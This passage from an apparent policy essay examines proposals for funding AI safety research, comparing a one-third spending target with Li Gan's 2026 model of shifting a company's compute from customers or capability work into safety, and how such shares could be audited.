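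The one-third figure is a recommendation, not an estimate from an expert elicitation. The paper has 25 authors, but it does not report separate estimates from them, a range, or what they would expect a fifth or a half to achieve. They compare the figure with the share of AI publications that are about safety, estimated at only 1% to 3%, and say that a third would make safety funding comparable to funding for more capable AI. This argument is about balance, and it would be equally persuasive whether safety research were very productive or hardly productive at all.

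A fixed share of AI spending is practical because it rises automatically when companies spend more, and nobody has to agree on the probability of extinction. But the need for safety research may not grow at the same rate as AI spending, and a company could meet the target by relabelling existing work as safety research.

The one-third share does not give a budget for an AI safety body either, since all of such a body's research is supposed to be about safety. Bengio and colleagues wrote that national institutions need far more money and talent than almost any current plan provides. But they doubted whether governments could quickly build the expertise to test AI reliably, so they wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe, with governments checking the evidence. This would move much of the cost of testing from the agency to the companies.

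### Dividing a company's computing power

Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asked a narrower question in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*: if an AI company has to put more of its computing power into safety research, where should it come from? Gan starts with a company that uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. In 18 months, the company goes from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. The chance of losing control of AI along the way is 75%, a figure Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

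If customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would have received in those 18 months, the company could raise the safety share from 5% to 14.8%, which would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The same loss of service lowers it to 51% if the company does most of the safety research early. In that plan, safety gets more than a third of the computing at the start and falls back to 5% by the halfway point. Early research helps more because it protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less because the early models are less useful to them. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the early plan cuts it to 14%.

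Taking the computing from capability research would instead delay better models. In Gan's baseline, the computing should come from customers if the company can quickly switch its research computing to serving them once development is finished. It should come from capability research if that takes more than about 64% of the total. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest that at least 73% of its spending on computing went on something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal work, so research's share is uncertain, but it suggests that the computing should come from research.

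These results also depend on how productive safety research is assumed to be. Gan set its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, based on another judgment by the AI Futures Project. The percentages follow from those judgments and are not forecasts. In the model, if safety research does not speed up AI, a regulator who has to fix the shares before knowing how productive it is loses at most 0.15 percentage points at the main budget. If it might speed up AI, the loss can reach 5.9 points. The side effects of safety research are therefore a better subject for an expert panel than another estimate of the chance of extinction.

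Both the one-third target and Gan's plans would require someone to check how companies use their computing. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026, but the estimate relied on rough labels for each job. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for independent auditors but sets no minimum for safety research. If a government set one, its AI safety body might have to examine a sample of jobs and decide which count as safety research. People who have audited data centres could estimate how many hours that would take.
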